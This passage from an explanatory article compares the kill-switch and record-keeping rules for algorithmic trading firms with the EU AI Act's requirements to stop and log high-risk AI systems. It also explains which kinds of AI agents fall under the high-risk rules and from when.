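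|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems |
| What they must be able to stop | Any or all unexecuted orders | The AI system, in a safe state |
| Required speed | Immediate cancellation; alerts within five seconds | No fixed time |
| Required records | The algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order | Automatic logs of events |
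| When it applies | Since January 2018 | From 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III lists certain uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses whether a person can afford a loan would normally have to meet the requirements from December 2027. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. The Act's credit assessment category excludes fraud detection, so an agent that only looks for fraudulent payments would not be high-risk on that ground.

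Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, companies have generally had to make clear to customers when a support agent is AI, but this rule doesn't require a way to stop the agent. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, but they cover companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, not each business that connects a model to its database.

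An agent that pays ordinary supplier invoices would probably remain outside the high-risk rules even after 2028. So would a coding agent like the one at PocketOS, unless it was part of a system with one of the listed uses.
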